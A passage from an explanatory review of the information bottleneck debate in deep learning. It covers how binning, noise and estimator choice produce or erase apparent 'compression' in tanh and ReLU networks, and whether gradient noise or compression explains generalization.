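Losing invariance also has an advantage. Amjad and Geiger note that exact mutual information does not reward a network for arranging its classes so that a simple rule can separate them. In one of their examples, the first class lies along the horizontal axis and the second along the upper part of the vertical axis. A network that outputs the sum of the two coordinates leaves no gap between the classes, while one that outputs only the vertical coordinate leaves a wide gap and handles noisy inputs better.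 The exact bottleneck objective does not rank the second network higher.

Noise or bins can make a measure sensitive to gaps of this kind. Amjad and Geiger therefore recommend choosing bins to reward such properties, but they consider any attempt to use bins to estimate the true mutual information bound to fail. On this view, a binned value might be worth tracking as a measure of how activations are arranged, but the theorems about mutual information do not apply to it, so its connection to generalization needs separate evidence. Saxe and colleagues were unsure whether robustness to this kind of noise affects generalization at all.

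### Real computers have finite precision

One reply is that real networks compute with finite precision. A single-precision number has 32 bits, so each activation can take at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) values. Every network that runs on a computer is therefore discrete, so its mutual information is finite. Activations that round to the same number are identical inputs to the next layer.

This is correct, but the rounding is far too fine to produce the 2017 curves, which came from 30 bins per neuron. Saxe and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same task with bins at full machine precision. In both the tanh and the ReLU networks, the measured information in most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Lorenzen and colleagues also expected 32-bit networks to lose almost no information, so they studied networks that compute with far fewer bits.

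Much coarser bins give nearly the same result. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy reproduce measurements of the 2017 network that used bins 0.0001 wide, which gives 20,000 bins between −1 and 1. The estimates were close to 12 bits for every hidden layer at almost every epoch.

At machine precision, Saxe and colleagues saw some compression only in the highest and smallest layers near the end of training, caused by extreme saturation. In single precision, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, so patterns that push a neuron beyond that point all produce the same activation. The network then does lose information about its input, but this happens long after the start of the compression phase that appears with 30 bins.

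## Changing the activation function and the bins

With bins at full machine precision, the measured information in most layers of the 2017 network hardly changes during training. The fall in the published curves must therefore depend on how the activations move relative to the 30 coarse bins. Saxe and colleagues tested this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* by changing the activation function and, separately, the placement of the bins. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018 and published an updated version in a physics journal in 2019.

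### From tanh to ReLU

Saxe and colleagues first repeated the original experiment using code from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. They kept the 4096 patterns and the layer widths of 12-10-7-5-4-3-2, and drew 256 random examples for each SGD step. (They describe seven hidden layers, but according to their figure captions the list includes the 12 inputs and 2 output neurons, which leaves five.) With tanh and the original bins, they again found a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. A failure to reproduce the original setup therefore cannot explain the different results that followed.

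They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and kept the two sigmoid output neurons. ReLU has no upper limit, so bins from −1 to 1 no longer covered the range of activations. After training, they found the smallest and largest activations of any neuron at any epoch and divided that range into 100 equal bins. In every ReLU layer, the measured information about the input rose throughout training. Only the sigmoid output layer compressed. The tanh and ReLU networks both did well on patterns outside the training set.

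In this comparison, the ReLU network had different bins as well as a different activation function. Saxe and colleagues point out that their bins did not cap the activations. No activation exceeded the top bin, so the result is the same as with equal bins that continue upwards without limit.

But the width of the bins still depends on the largest activation of the whole run. If this were 10, each bin would be 0.1 wide, and activations below 0.5 early in training would occupy only five bins. As the activations grew, they would spread over more bins, and the measured information would tend to rise even if the network had always distinguished the same inputs. The nonzero ReLU activations did spread out during training. So the rising ReLU curve depends on the size of the activations relative to the bins, just as the falling tanh curve does.

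### Larger networks, other functions and other estimators

The result might have been a quirk of a tiny network, an artificial task or the binning method. To check, Saxe and colleagues trained two larger networks on MNIST, one with tanh and one with ReLU. Each had 784 inputs, one per pixel, then hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons, and 10 outputs. The tanh layers compressed and the ReLU layers did not, again with the exception of the sigmoid output layer. (A figure caption in the 2018 version says that the tanh network did not compress, which contradicts the text. The 2019 version corrects it.)

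This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small task. Each MNIST curve comes from a single training run, because the calculation took too much computation to repeat. The last three hidden layers were also made narrow because the estimator is more accurate with fewer neurons.

The estimator in question was a *kernel density estimator*. It adds imaginary Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the activations, so that each of the P examples becomes a small cloud centred on its activations hᵢ, and then calculates how much the clouds overlap. This gives an upper bound on the mutual information:

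I(X;T) ≤ −(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)]

If all the examples have the same activations, every exponential is 1, the average in square brackets is 1 and the bound is 0 bits. If all the activations are far apart, the exponentials are negligible except when an example is compared with itself. The average is then 1/P and the bound is log₂ P, or about 13.3 bits for the 10,000 MNIST test images. Four examples that form two tight, widely separated pairs give a bound of 1 bit.

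This formula depends on the network only through the distances between its activations, relative to σ. Saxe and colleagues set σ² to 0.1, so two activations 0.3 apart overlap heavily, while two that are 1 apart hardly overlap. The estimate falls when activations move closer together, even if they all remain distinct.

They also applied the kernel estimator to the original task and averaged over 50 runs. The tanh layers compressed, though less than they had with bins, and the ReLU layers did not. On the same task they tried two further activation functions:

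- *Softsign*, x/(1 + |x|), flattens on both sides like tanh, but much more slowly. An input of 3 gives 0.75, where tanh gives 0.995. Softsign layers compressed modestly, less than tanh layers.
- *Softplus*, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smoothed version of ReLU. Softplus layers did not compress. They generally kept more information about the input than ReLU layers, because softplus never flattens all the way to zero.

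The softsign result supports the explanation that saturation on both sides causes the measured compression. Softsign saturates more gently than tanh, and it produced less compression.

The last method was a *nearest-neighbour estimator*, which estimates the entropy of a layer from the distance between each example's activations and those of a near neighbour, here the second nearest. With noise Z added for the analysis, I(X;T) = H(T) − H(Z). H(Z) is constant, so a fall in H(T) means that the mutual information falls too. Over 50 runs on the original task, the entropy fell in several tanh layers but in none of the ReLU layers.

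This argument has a gap. The identity holds for activations with noise added, but Saxe and colleagues seem to have run the estimator on activations without noise, judging by the tiny correction they needed to keep the formula finite whenever an example had exactly the same activations as at least two others. Their curves are probably better read as a measure of how tightly the activations pack together.

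### A network with three neurons

To see why tanh compresses and ReLU does not, Saxe and colleagues built a network small enough to analyse exactly, with one input, one hidden and one output neuron. The input X has a standard normal distribution. The hidden neuron multiplies X by a weight w and applies the activation function, which for tanh gives h = tanh(wX). They then divide the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replace h with T, the bin that contains it.

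As in the 2017 experiment, the mutual information is just the entropy of the binned values:

I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the probability that an input lands in bin i. If the bin runs from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, the inputs that land in it lie between tanh⁻¹(bᵢ)/w and tanh⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w, and the normal distribution gives the probability of that range without any sampling. The table shows the results for four weights, along with the values for a ReLU neuron whose bins have the same width (1/15) and continue upwards without limit.

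| Weight w | tanh: share of inputs in the two end bins | tanh: I(X;T) in bits | ReLU: I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 | 6.8 |

For tanh, the measured information rises and then falls as the weight grows. At w = 0.1, almost all the activations are close to zero and fall into a few central bins. At w = 1, they spread nearly evenly over all 30 bins, and the information approaches its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits.

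Beyond that point the activations saturate. The top bin covers activations from 0.933 to 1, which correspond to values of wX above 1.68. At w = 1, fewer than 5% of inputs are large enough to land there. At w = 10 an input only has to exceed 0.168, and at w = 100 only 0.0168. Nearly every positive input then lands in the top bin and nearly every negative input in the bottom one, so T records little more than the sign of X. Positive and negative inputs are equally likely, so the sign carries exactly 1 bit. The remaining 0.15 bits at w = 100 come from the 1.3% of inputs that still land in the bins between.

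The neuron itself still preserves these distinctions. At w = 10, inputs of 0.5 and 1 give activations of about 0.99991 and 0.999999996. These activations fall in the same bin, but the output neuron receives them as different numbers.

A ReLU neuron behaves differently because it saturates on one side only. Half of the inputs are negative, and their outputs always fall in the bin that contains zero. The outputs for positive inputs spread over more bins as the weight grows. Once the weight is large, each doubling adds about one bit of information for the positive inputs, or half a bit averaged over all inputs, so the total rises without limit.

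This model explains the curves of a real network only if training makes the weights grow. Saxe and colleagues argue that this growth is practically unavoidable with tanh. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a network with small weights can compute only an approximately linear function of its input. To learn anything nonlinear, it has to increase its weights until some examples reach the curved part of tanh. The weights did grow in the networks that Saxe and colleagues trained.

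Their histograms of activations also fit this account. In the tanh network, the activations of the final three layers eventually piled up in the top and bottom bins. In the ReLU network, a roughly constant fraction of activations stayed at zero while the rest dispersed. The ReLU network's sigmoid output layer also reached its two limits, and it was the only layer in that network to compress. This layer is a helpful control because it was trained in the same network as the ReLU layers.

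Saturation also offers a simpler explanation of why training slows down during the compression phase, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed to diffusion. The gradient passed back through a tanh neuron is proportional to the slope of tanh, which is 1 at zero but only about 0.01 at an input of 3. Saturated neurons therefore pass back very little of the error, and the weights that feed into them change slowly.

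The three-neuron model has only one input and one hidden neuron, so it can't rule out causes of compression that require more neurons. In a larger network, several neurons in a layer could come to respond in nearly the same way, or the weights could cancel out input directions irrelevant to the task. Saxe and colleagues therefore looked for these effects in larger networks with purely linear activations, and found no compression there either.

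### Moving the bins

Replacing tanh with ReLU changes the network as well as the measurement. In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues kept the tanh network and the training procedure and changed only the bins. They spaced the bins evenly in each neuron's *net input*, the weighted sum it receives before applying tanh, instead of in its activation. To get the bin edges, they took evenly spaced values from −50 to 50 and passed each one through tanh. The resulting bins are narrow near −1 and 1, where tanh is flat, and wide in the middle.

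Measured this way, most layers of the same tanh network no longer compressed. This happens because a larger weight spreads the inputs over more bins when the bins are equally wide in wX. In the three-neuron model, with bins 1 unit wide that cover the whole range, the information rises from about 2.1 bits at w = 1 to 5.4 bits at w = 10 and 8.7 bits at w = 100. For the same neuron and inputs, with bins that are equally wide in tanh(wX), it falls from 4.9 to 2.0 to 1.15 bits at those weights.

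The new bins are no more correct than the old ones. Thirty equal intervals between −50 and 50 would each be 3.3 units wide, and two of them would cover every activation between −0.997 and 0.997. With small weights, nearly all the inputs would fall into those two bins, and the measurement would miss almost all the differences in the neuron's responses. The data processing inequality also fails for these curves, as it can for any bins that exist only in the analysis. Saxe and colleagues use the new spacing to show that different bins can produce markedly different results, but they do not recommend it. The network itself does no binning, so its operation gives no reason to prefer one set of bins over another.

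One could defend equal-width bins for the activation on practical grounds. The next layer receives the activation, not the net input, so unless its weights are very large, it will respond nearly the same way to 0.9999 and 0.99999. A fall in the binned information would then indicate that many inputs produce activations so close together that a layer with modest weights would respond to them almost identically. This closeness is reasonable to measure, but how much it matters depends on the weights that follow, and it does not show that the layer has lost the information.

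### The exchange on OpenReview

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby defended their work in 2017 on OpenReview, the website where ICLR conducts its reviews in public, while the paper challenging it was still under review. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, the response was titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". In it, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases. On this view, ReLU networks also compress, but poor estimation had hidden the compression.

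Saxe and colleagues responded with further experiments using the kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimators, and still did not find the two phases in ReLU networks. Other researchers later found them there with a newer estimator. Lorenzen and colleagues thought the dispute exposed a problem with how both sides had approximated mutual information.

The 2019 version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* gives a more basic answer to the criticism. Its introduction adds that the effect of the activation function "is not simply a question of finding more accurate mutual information estimation techniques". An analyst first has to choose which quantity to measure, by deciding how much noise to add or where to put the bins. How accurately an estimator computes that quantity from a sample is a separate matter.

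For example, a normally distributed activation with variance 1 carries ½ log₂ 11, or about 1.7 bits, about the input when the added noise has variance 0.1, and about 5.0 bits when the noise has variance 0.001. Both values come from an exact calculation, so a better estimator could not bring them closer together. Saxe and colleagues cite their linear networks for the same reason, since they could calculate the mutual information in those networks exactly once they had fixed the noise.

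This distinction weakens the complaint about poor estimation, at least for the original task. With all 4096 patterns available, the binned values are exact for the chosen bins, both in the 2017 experiment and in the repetition with ReLU. The choice of bins is still open to criticism, but we can't use the true I(X;T) to decide which bins are right. In exact arithmetic it stays at 12 bits in every tanh layer, so a more accurate estimator would show less compression in the tanh network.

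The ReLU example in the response counts against a broader claim in the introduction of the 2018 version, that ReLU "does not exhibit a compression phase". Experiments with a few architectures on two datasets could not establish that for all ReLU networks, and a single ReLU network with a compression phase is enough to refute it. Such a network would not refute the finding that the same tanh network compresses with one set of bins and, in most layers, does not with another. Because of that finding, a falling curve alone does not show that a network is losing information about its input.

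The 2019 version is more careful about ReLU. The sentence in the introduction now applies only to "standard training procedures", and the abstract attributes the original claims to the assumptions needed for a finite mutual information. In the discussion, Saxe and colleagues write only that functions like ReLU "do not always compress". They also limit their doubts about the bottleneck theory to ordinary deterministic networks, and suggest that the theory could still lead to new training methods for networks that are themselves noisy or quantized (restricted to a small set of discrete values).

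## Measurements with added noise, adaptive estimators and exact computation

After the exchange on OpenReview, some researchers looked for better ways to estimate mutual information in ordinary networks. Others changed the networks, by building noise into them or by rounding their activations during training, so that I(X;T) would be finite and could vary.

### Bins that adapt to the activations

Saxe and colleagues had sorted the activations of their ReLU network into equal-width bins that ran up to the largest activation in the whole training run. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that a single range cannot suit every layer at every epoch. In their own ReLU network, the largest activation varied by up to a factor of 100 between layers and epochs, so in some layers all the activations could land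 in the lowest bin.

Their method sets new bin edges for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. Suppose a layer has one neuron, and eight inputs give activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 8. Four bins of equal width between 0 and 8 put seven inputs in the first bin and one in the last, which gives an entropy of 0.54 bits. Four adaptive bins hold two inputs each, which gives 2 bits. For a layer with several neurons, the estimate is again the entropy of the lists of bins.

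Fixed bins group activations that are within a set distance of each other, while adaptive bins group activations that are close compared with the others in the layer at that epoch. Dividing every activation by ten therefore leaves an adaptive estimate unchanged, so adaptive binning avoids the rescaling problem that Saxe and colleagues found in their linear network.

However, adaptive bins can miss the effect that started the dispute. For a single tanh neuron, 30 fixed bins gave 4.9 bits at a weight of 1 and 1.15 bits at a weight of 100. A larger weight doesn't change the order of the activations, so 30 adaptive bins give 4.9 bits at both weights, unless rounding makes some activations identical. Adaptive bins also make comparisons between epochs harder to interpret. Two activations that stay at 0.50 and 0.52 can fall in separate bins at one epoch and in the same bin later, only because other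 activations have moved.

Chelombiev and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons on the 2017 task, using 50 random starting points for each activation function. ReLU networks varied widely between starting points. In one example some hidden layers compressed first and fitted afterwards, in another they only fitted, and in a third they hardly moved on the information plane. The average over all 50 was almost flat because the rises and falls mostly cancelled out. Tanh networks compressed most strongly on average, but networks using ELU, Swish or a centred version of softplus, which do not saturate on both sides, also compressed.

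They got similar results for a ReLU network by adapting the kernel density estimator, setting the noise variance to 0.001 times the layer's largest activation at that epoch. As described, this corrects for scale only partly, because doubling every activation quadruples the squared distances between them but only doubles the noise variance. The estimate can therefore still rise as activations grow.

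ReLU networks compressed most clearly when trained with *L2 regularization*, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training objective. The compression came late in training, and with a stronger penalty, all the layers moved towards a single point on the information plane. L2 regularization tends to shrink activations, which would by itself lower an estimate made with fixed bins. But uniform shrinkage doesn't affect an estimate made with adaptive bins, so these networks must have changed in some other way. Perhaps more activations were exactly zero, or neurons responded more alike.

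Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their estimators rigorously and that their networks were very small. Their results are evidence against the claim that compression in a binned measurement requires an activation function that saturates on both sides. The results can't show that the networks lost information, because the adaptive bins, like the fixed ones, exist only in the analysis.

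The same limit applies to EDGE, an estimator that Morteza Noshad, Yu Zeng and Alfred Hero introduced in 2019. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, they tested it on the ReLU counterexample from Saxe and colleagues and observed both phases. Geiger lists the method as binning combined with hashing, which assigns a very large number of activation patterns to a limited number of groups. A fall in such an estimate means that more inputs share a group, which can happen while all their activations remain distinct.

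### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, changed the network instead of the estimator. Every hidden neuron adds a fresh random number to its output each time the network runs, in training as well as in use:

T_k = f_k(T_{k−1}) + Z_k

Here f_k is the usual calculation of layer k, and Z_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The next layer receives the noisy value, whereas Saxe and colleagues added noise only to their measurements.

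The noise makes I(X;T) finite because it limits how finely a layer can distinguish its inputs. Activations now vary even when the input is known, so H(T|X) is no longer minus infinity. By Shannon's formula for noisy channels, a tanh neuron can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/s²) bits, or about 7.6 bits for s = 0.005. Training can raise or lower the information within that limit. The data processing inequality also holds.

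A noisy network is of little interest unless it behaves like an ordinary one, so Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on MNIST with different amounts of noise. The noiseless network made about 50 errors on the validation images. The noisy networks made 50 errors at s = 0.05, 51 at s = 0.1, 86 at s = 0.2 and about 2,200 at s = 0.5. At the low noise levels, the activations also closely resembled those of the noiseless network.

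To estimate I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), they proceeded in four steps:

1. Run many inputs through the network and record a layer's activations just before it adds its own noise.
2. Centre a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation s on each recorded point. The entropy of all the clouds together estimates H(T).
3. Run one input many times, with new noise in the earlier layers each time, and repeat the calculation. Averaging the result over inputs estimates H(T|X).
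4. Subtract the second estimate from the first.

The clouds resemble those of the kernel density estimator, but their width is the network's own noise level, so the analyst cannot vary it without changing the network.

The method works only for small layers. The upper bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples but grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report a proof that every good estimator for this problem needs exponentially many samples. Even for the tiny 2017 network, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats (1.2 bits) would have taken 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the results.

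### Why the information falls

Goldfeld and colleagues explained the curves with one noisy tanh neuron and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label, and the input 3 has the other. At first the weight is zero, so all four inputs give the same activation and the neuron carries no information about them. As the weight grows, the four activations move apart. If the noise is small enough that all four can be distinguished, the neuron carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

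As the weight keeps growing, tanh pushes the three activations with the same label towards −1. Once two of them are too close to tell apart under the noise, about 1.5 bits remain. Once the third joins them, the neuron's output distinguishes only those three inputs from the fourth, which leaves 0.81 bits. This equals the entropy of the label, so the remaining information is just enough to identify the label. In the actual run, the two drops came at around epochs 1,000 and 10,000.

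With much more noise, the three activations are indistinguishable from the start. The mutual information then only rises, as the two classes move apart, even though the weight grows just as it does with less noise. Real internal noise makes the mutual information well defined, but whether this information falls during training still depends on the noise level.

The same mechanism appeared in a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network with s = 0.005, which reached 97% test accuracy. Its fifth layer has three neurons, so its activations can be plotted as points in a cube. The information in this layer rose until epoch 28, while the points spread out along a curve. Around epoch 80, the points began to cluster and the information fell. It fell further as saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube. Most of the points in a cluster came from inputs with the same label.

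Goldfeld and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped the weights from growing large enough to saturate most of the neurons. Test accuracy was 98%, tight clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. This supports Saxe and colleagues' account of saturation.

Networks can also lose information about the input without saturation. A linear version with s = 0.01 did so because it projected its inputs onto fewer dimensions, where some of them clustered. Goldfeld and colleagues also constructed a two-neuron example with leaky ReLU, a function that never flattens, in which information about the input falls as same-class activations merge. They chose its starting weights to make the effect easy to see, so the example shows that compression without saturation is possible but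 doesn't show that it is common. They found almost no compression in the ReLU version of the 2017 network. Some activations gathered at zero while others spread out along the positive side, and the two effects roughly balanced.

In all these small networks, the entropy of the binned activations closely followed the true mutual information, though the values differed. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binned measurements of ordinary networks had been tracking clustering.

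### A network trained to compress

A noisy network can also learn how much noise to add. Herwana and Kadian (2022) used such a network in *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* to test for the two phases on MNIST. Its encoder maps each image to a Gaussian distribution over 40 numbers, and the rest of the network receives a random draw, Z, from that distribution. They report that this network, which uses ReLU activations, first fits and then compresses.

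Their result provides little evidence about whether ordinary training compresses, because they trained on the information bottleneck objective itself, which explicitly penalizes I(X;Z). This objective left open whether the network would fit and compress in sequence or at the same time.

They also plotted an upper bound on I(X;Z), not the information itself. The bound compares the distribution of Z for each image with a fixed reference distribution r(z), here a standard Gaussian:

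average D_KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] = I(X;Z) + D_KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)]

The bound can fall either because the information falls or because the overall distribution of Z moves closer to the reference. Herwana and Kadian also computed a second upper bound and took the smaller of the two. To their surprise, the noise around each image's encoding kept shrinking during the compression phase. Less noise would normally let Z carry more information about the image, so either the encodings also moved closer together or the bound became tighter.

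### Geometric compression

Goldfeld and colleagues had found clustering wherever the information fell. *Geometric compression* is the broader term for activations of different inputs moving closer together, whether or not any information is lost. Geiger includes two kinds of change under it: a whole layer can shrink, or its activations can cluster. The measurements respond to these changes differently:

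| Measurement | The whole layer shrinks | Same-class activations cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Exact I(X;T) without noise | No change | No change unless activations become identical |
| Fixed bins, or noise added only for analysis | Usually falls | Usually falls |
| Adaptive bins | No change | Falls only if inputs come to share combinations of bins |
| Noise inside the network | Falls | Falls if the noise had not already hidden the differences |

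Geiger's review covers 20 entries in the literature on information planes. Lorenzen and colleagues count six that observed compression, five that did not, and nine with mixed results. In many of the deterministic networks, the true information could not have fallen, so Geiger interprets the compression as geometric. The results would contradict each other if they were read as claims about lost information.

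On this reading, most of the earlier results are compatible. The activations moved closer together in the 2017 tanh network and spread apart in the ReLU network that Saxe and colleagues measured. Chelombiev and colleagues used estimators that discount changes in overall scale, and the remaining changes varied from one initialization to another.

A few studies in the review measure a finite mutual information that can change. One found compression in networks whose activations can only be +1 or −1, while another computed exact values for randomly switching binary neurons and found none. Geometric compression therefore explains many of the curves that researchers had interpreted as a loss of information, but it doesn't show whether networks with a real limit on their precision lose information.

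Binned estimates can also miss geometric compression. In the MNIST network that Goldfeld and colleagues trained, even two bins per neuron gave nearly every image its own pattern. The binned entropy stayed at about 9.21 nats (13.3 bits, the logarithm of the number of images, 10,000) in every layer at every epoch. A layer of 128 neurons with two bins each has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, so even tightly clustered images rarely share one. Yet the distances between activations showed clear clustering. After one epoch, distances within classes had separated from distances between classes in the two fully connected layers.

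Goldfeld and colleagues proposed studying clustering in its own right. Geiger makes the weaker claim that shrinking or clustering is consistent with the compression that many estimators show.

Later evidence suggests that clustering and information do not always go together, even when the information is finite. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) compared about 500 trained models on five datasets of images and text. Some models learned how much noise to add to each input's representation. Others used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies activations by random numbers centred on 1. The paper proves that I(X;Z) is finite for Gaussian dropout under broad conditions. It measures clustering as the spread within classes divided by the squared distance between class centres, so a small value means tight clusters.

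Adilova and colleagues found evidence that clustering does not always lower the information. On the training data, the rank correlation between information and their clustering measure was −0.75 for the models with learned noise and −0.46 for those with dropout, so models with tighter clusters tended to carry more information about the input. The relationship also varied across dropout settings, with correlations of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three of them.

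This is possible because a layer can lose information either when its activations move closer together or when its noise grows. Suppose that the encodings of one class have a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 along one dimension. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the representation carries ½ log₂ 101, or 3.3 bits, about which member of the class the input was. With noise of standard deviation 1, it carries only 0.007 bits. The larger noise also makes the measured cluster ten times wider, so the looser cluster carries less information. Goldfeld and colleagues held the noise fixed and followed one network through training, so only the positions of the activations could change. Adilova and colleagues compared different models at the end of training.

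### Exact values in networks with coarse activations

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by rounding every activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits), spaced evenly between the lowest and highest activations in its layer. The network passed the rounded values to the next layer, including during training. This resembles binning, except that later layers never receive the finer differences that rounding removes. On a finite dataset, I(X;T) is then exactly the entropy of the rounded activations.

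They trained the 2017 network on the 2017 task for 8,000 epochs, 50 times with tanh and 50 times with ReLU. The softmax output layer fitted and then compressed in both. In the tanh network, the last hidden layer also compressed, after a fitting phase interrupted by a small compression, while information in the earlier hidden layers stayed close to the maximum throughout. In the ReLU network, the hidden layers fitted but showed little or no compression. Information about the input rose slightly in the last hidden layer after about 1,800 epochs.

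Lorenzen and colleagues found that rounding a tanh network to 256 levels produces compression that estimation error cannot explain, but only in the output and one hidden layer. When they used 32 bits, almost no information was lost between layers. The 2017 network had no such rounding, so these findings are too narrow to support their conclusion that the 2017 results were not artifacts of binning.

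When Lorenzen and colleagues used 4 bits, or 16 levels, more of the tanh layers separated on the information plane, and the plot resembled the original one. These networks were also less accurate. They infer that binned estimates discard differences between activations that a network needs for its task.

On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues found small compression phases in ReLU layers as well. This network had hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons, and its accuracy reached only about 90% because it had to represent every image with two numbers. Networks with wider layers, including a simple convolutional one, reached about 95% or more, but their hidden layers kept nearly all the information about the input, even at 8-bit precision. Exact measurement is therefore least informative for the networks that perform well. Lorenzen and colleagues had hoped to resolve the controversy but write that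 they could not, because whether compression occurs depends on the architecture.

### What a finite sample can establish

For large networks with real noise, researchers have to estimate mutual information from samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (David McAllester and Karl Stratos, 2020) proves that if a method makes no assumptions about the distribution, a high-confidence lower bound from N samples cannot exceed the order of log N, however large the true mutual information is. For N = 10,000, log₂ N is 13.3 bits.

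The limit appears when T is an exact copy of X, so that I(X;T) = H(X). Suppose 10,000 samples all turn out to be different. They could have come from a continuous distribution, for which the information is infinite, or from a list of 100 million equally likely values, for which it is 26.6 bits. A sample from that list contains about 50 million pairs, each with a one in 100 million chance of matching, so it has no repeats about 61% of the time. A method that gave more than 26.6 bits whenever there were no repeats would therefore overestimate the information in at least 61% of samples from the list. With N samples the ceiling is 2 log₂ N, so doubling the sample raises it by only 2 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, samples.

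The binned value of 13.3 bits in the MNIST network is the entropy of a list of 10,000 distinct images, and is exact if those images are the only possible inputs. McAllester and Stratos studied the different problem of inferring the information in a wider population from a sample.

Their limit does not rule out every measurement. Lorenzen and colleagues knew all 4096 inputs of the 2017 task and their probabilities, so they had nothing to infer. Goldfeld and colleagues used their knowledge of the noise, but their method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the width of the layer.

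Ivan Butakov and colleagues try to make this estimation easier in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2024). They take networks with internal noise, compress the high-dimensional inputs and activations into much shorter descriptions, and estimate the mutual information between those. By the data processing inequality, the descriptions can share less information than the originals but not more. A fall in the estimate could therefore mean either that the layer lost information or that the compression preserved less of it.

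To estimate the mutual information between the input and Z in their dropout networks, Adilova and colleagues fitted one model to the overall distribution of Z and another to its distribution given the input, then subtracted the second entropy estimate from the first. Each model tends to overestimate its entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low and is not a guaranteed bound. Lower bounds often level off when the true information is large, but this estimate does not. Their estimates were orders of magnitude larger than the logarithm of the number of classes. They warn that such estimates can depend heavily on the choice of estimator in high dimensions, and that their conclusions hold only for the estimators they used.

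## Whether gradient noise causes compression and compression causes generalization

To test whether gradient noise causes compression, or whether compression causes good generalization, researchers have to change the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes with it.

### Training without gradient noise

Full-batch gradient descent uses every training example at every step, so training is not random once the starting weights are fixed. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with both full-batch gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Their SGD used one example per step, which makes the updates especially noisy.

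If diffusion caused compression, the tanh network should have compressed with SGD but not with full-batch gradient descent. It compressed strongly with both, so gradient noise is not necessary for the measured compression. The ReLU curves also looked much the same under the two methods. Saturation explains the result more easily, since the weights of a tanh network grow with or without noise.

Noise could still affect when compression starts. Shwartz-Ziv later found that batch size changes this timing, which might be because batch size changes how quickly neurons saturate. But that is a much weaker claim than the original claim that noise causes compression.

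The other evidence for diffusion was the sudden drop in the gradients' signal-to-noise ratio at about the time compression began. Saxe and colleagues found the same drop in every layer of their ReLU networks, which did not compress. They also found it in training on MNIST and in a linear network with three neurons.

The three-neuron network shows why the ratio drops so commonly. Its weights start small, so larger weights would reduce the error on nearly all the examples, and their gradients agree. Near the minimum of the error, the average gradient approaches zero, but the gradients of individual examples still point in different directions. The ratio therefore drops even in full-batch training, where the updates contain no noise, if one computes it across individual examples. A low ratio indicates that training has come close to a minimum, not necessarily that the weights are diffusing.

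### Random weights and uncertain inputs

Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the diffusion argument, which draws a conclusion about H(X|T) from the entropy of the weights. That entropy measures uncertainty about the weights across training runs, whereas H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the inputs to one network whose weights are fixed.

High entropy in the weights across training runs doesn't imply that any one trained network compresses its input. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which is −1 or 1, the input X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and T = wX. If half of all training runs end with each value of w, the weight has the highest possible entropy, 1 bit. Someone who sees T = 1 without knowing w can't tell whether X was 1 or −1. But w is fixed in any particular trained network, so T determines X. H(X|T) is therefore 0, and I(X;T) is 1 bit, the full entropy of X.

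The information plane shows values for individual trained networks, or averages of those values, so randomness across runs does not lower them. The argument would need a separate proof that most weights that give a small training error make inputs harder to tell apart. But for tanh networks computed exactly on the 2017 task, almost all weights keep every input distinct.

### Generalization with and without compression

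Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. Saxe and colleagues examined this using linear networks, for which they could calculate both the generalization error and, after assuming a noise level, the mutual information.

In their *student-teacher* setup, a student network learns from examples generated by a fixed teacher network. The teacher computes Y = W₀X + ε, where W₀ is a matrix of random weights and ε is unpredictable noise. A student with one hidden layer computes W₂W₁X. Its expected error on new examples is the variance of ε plus a term that depends only on the squared distance between W₂W₁ and W₀.

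The true I(X;T) is infinite here, so Saxe and colleagues added noise of variance s² = 1 to the hidden activations for the analysis. The information is then

I(X;T) = log |W₁W₁ᵀ + s²I| − log |s²I|

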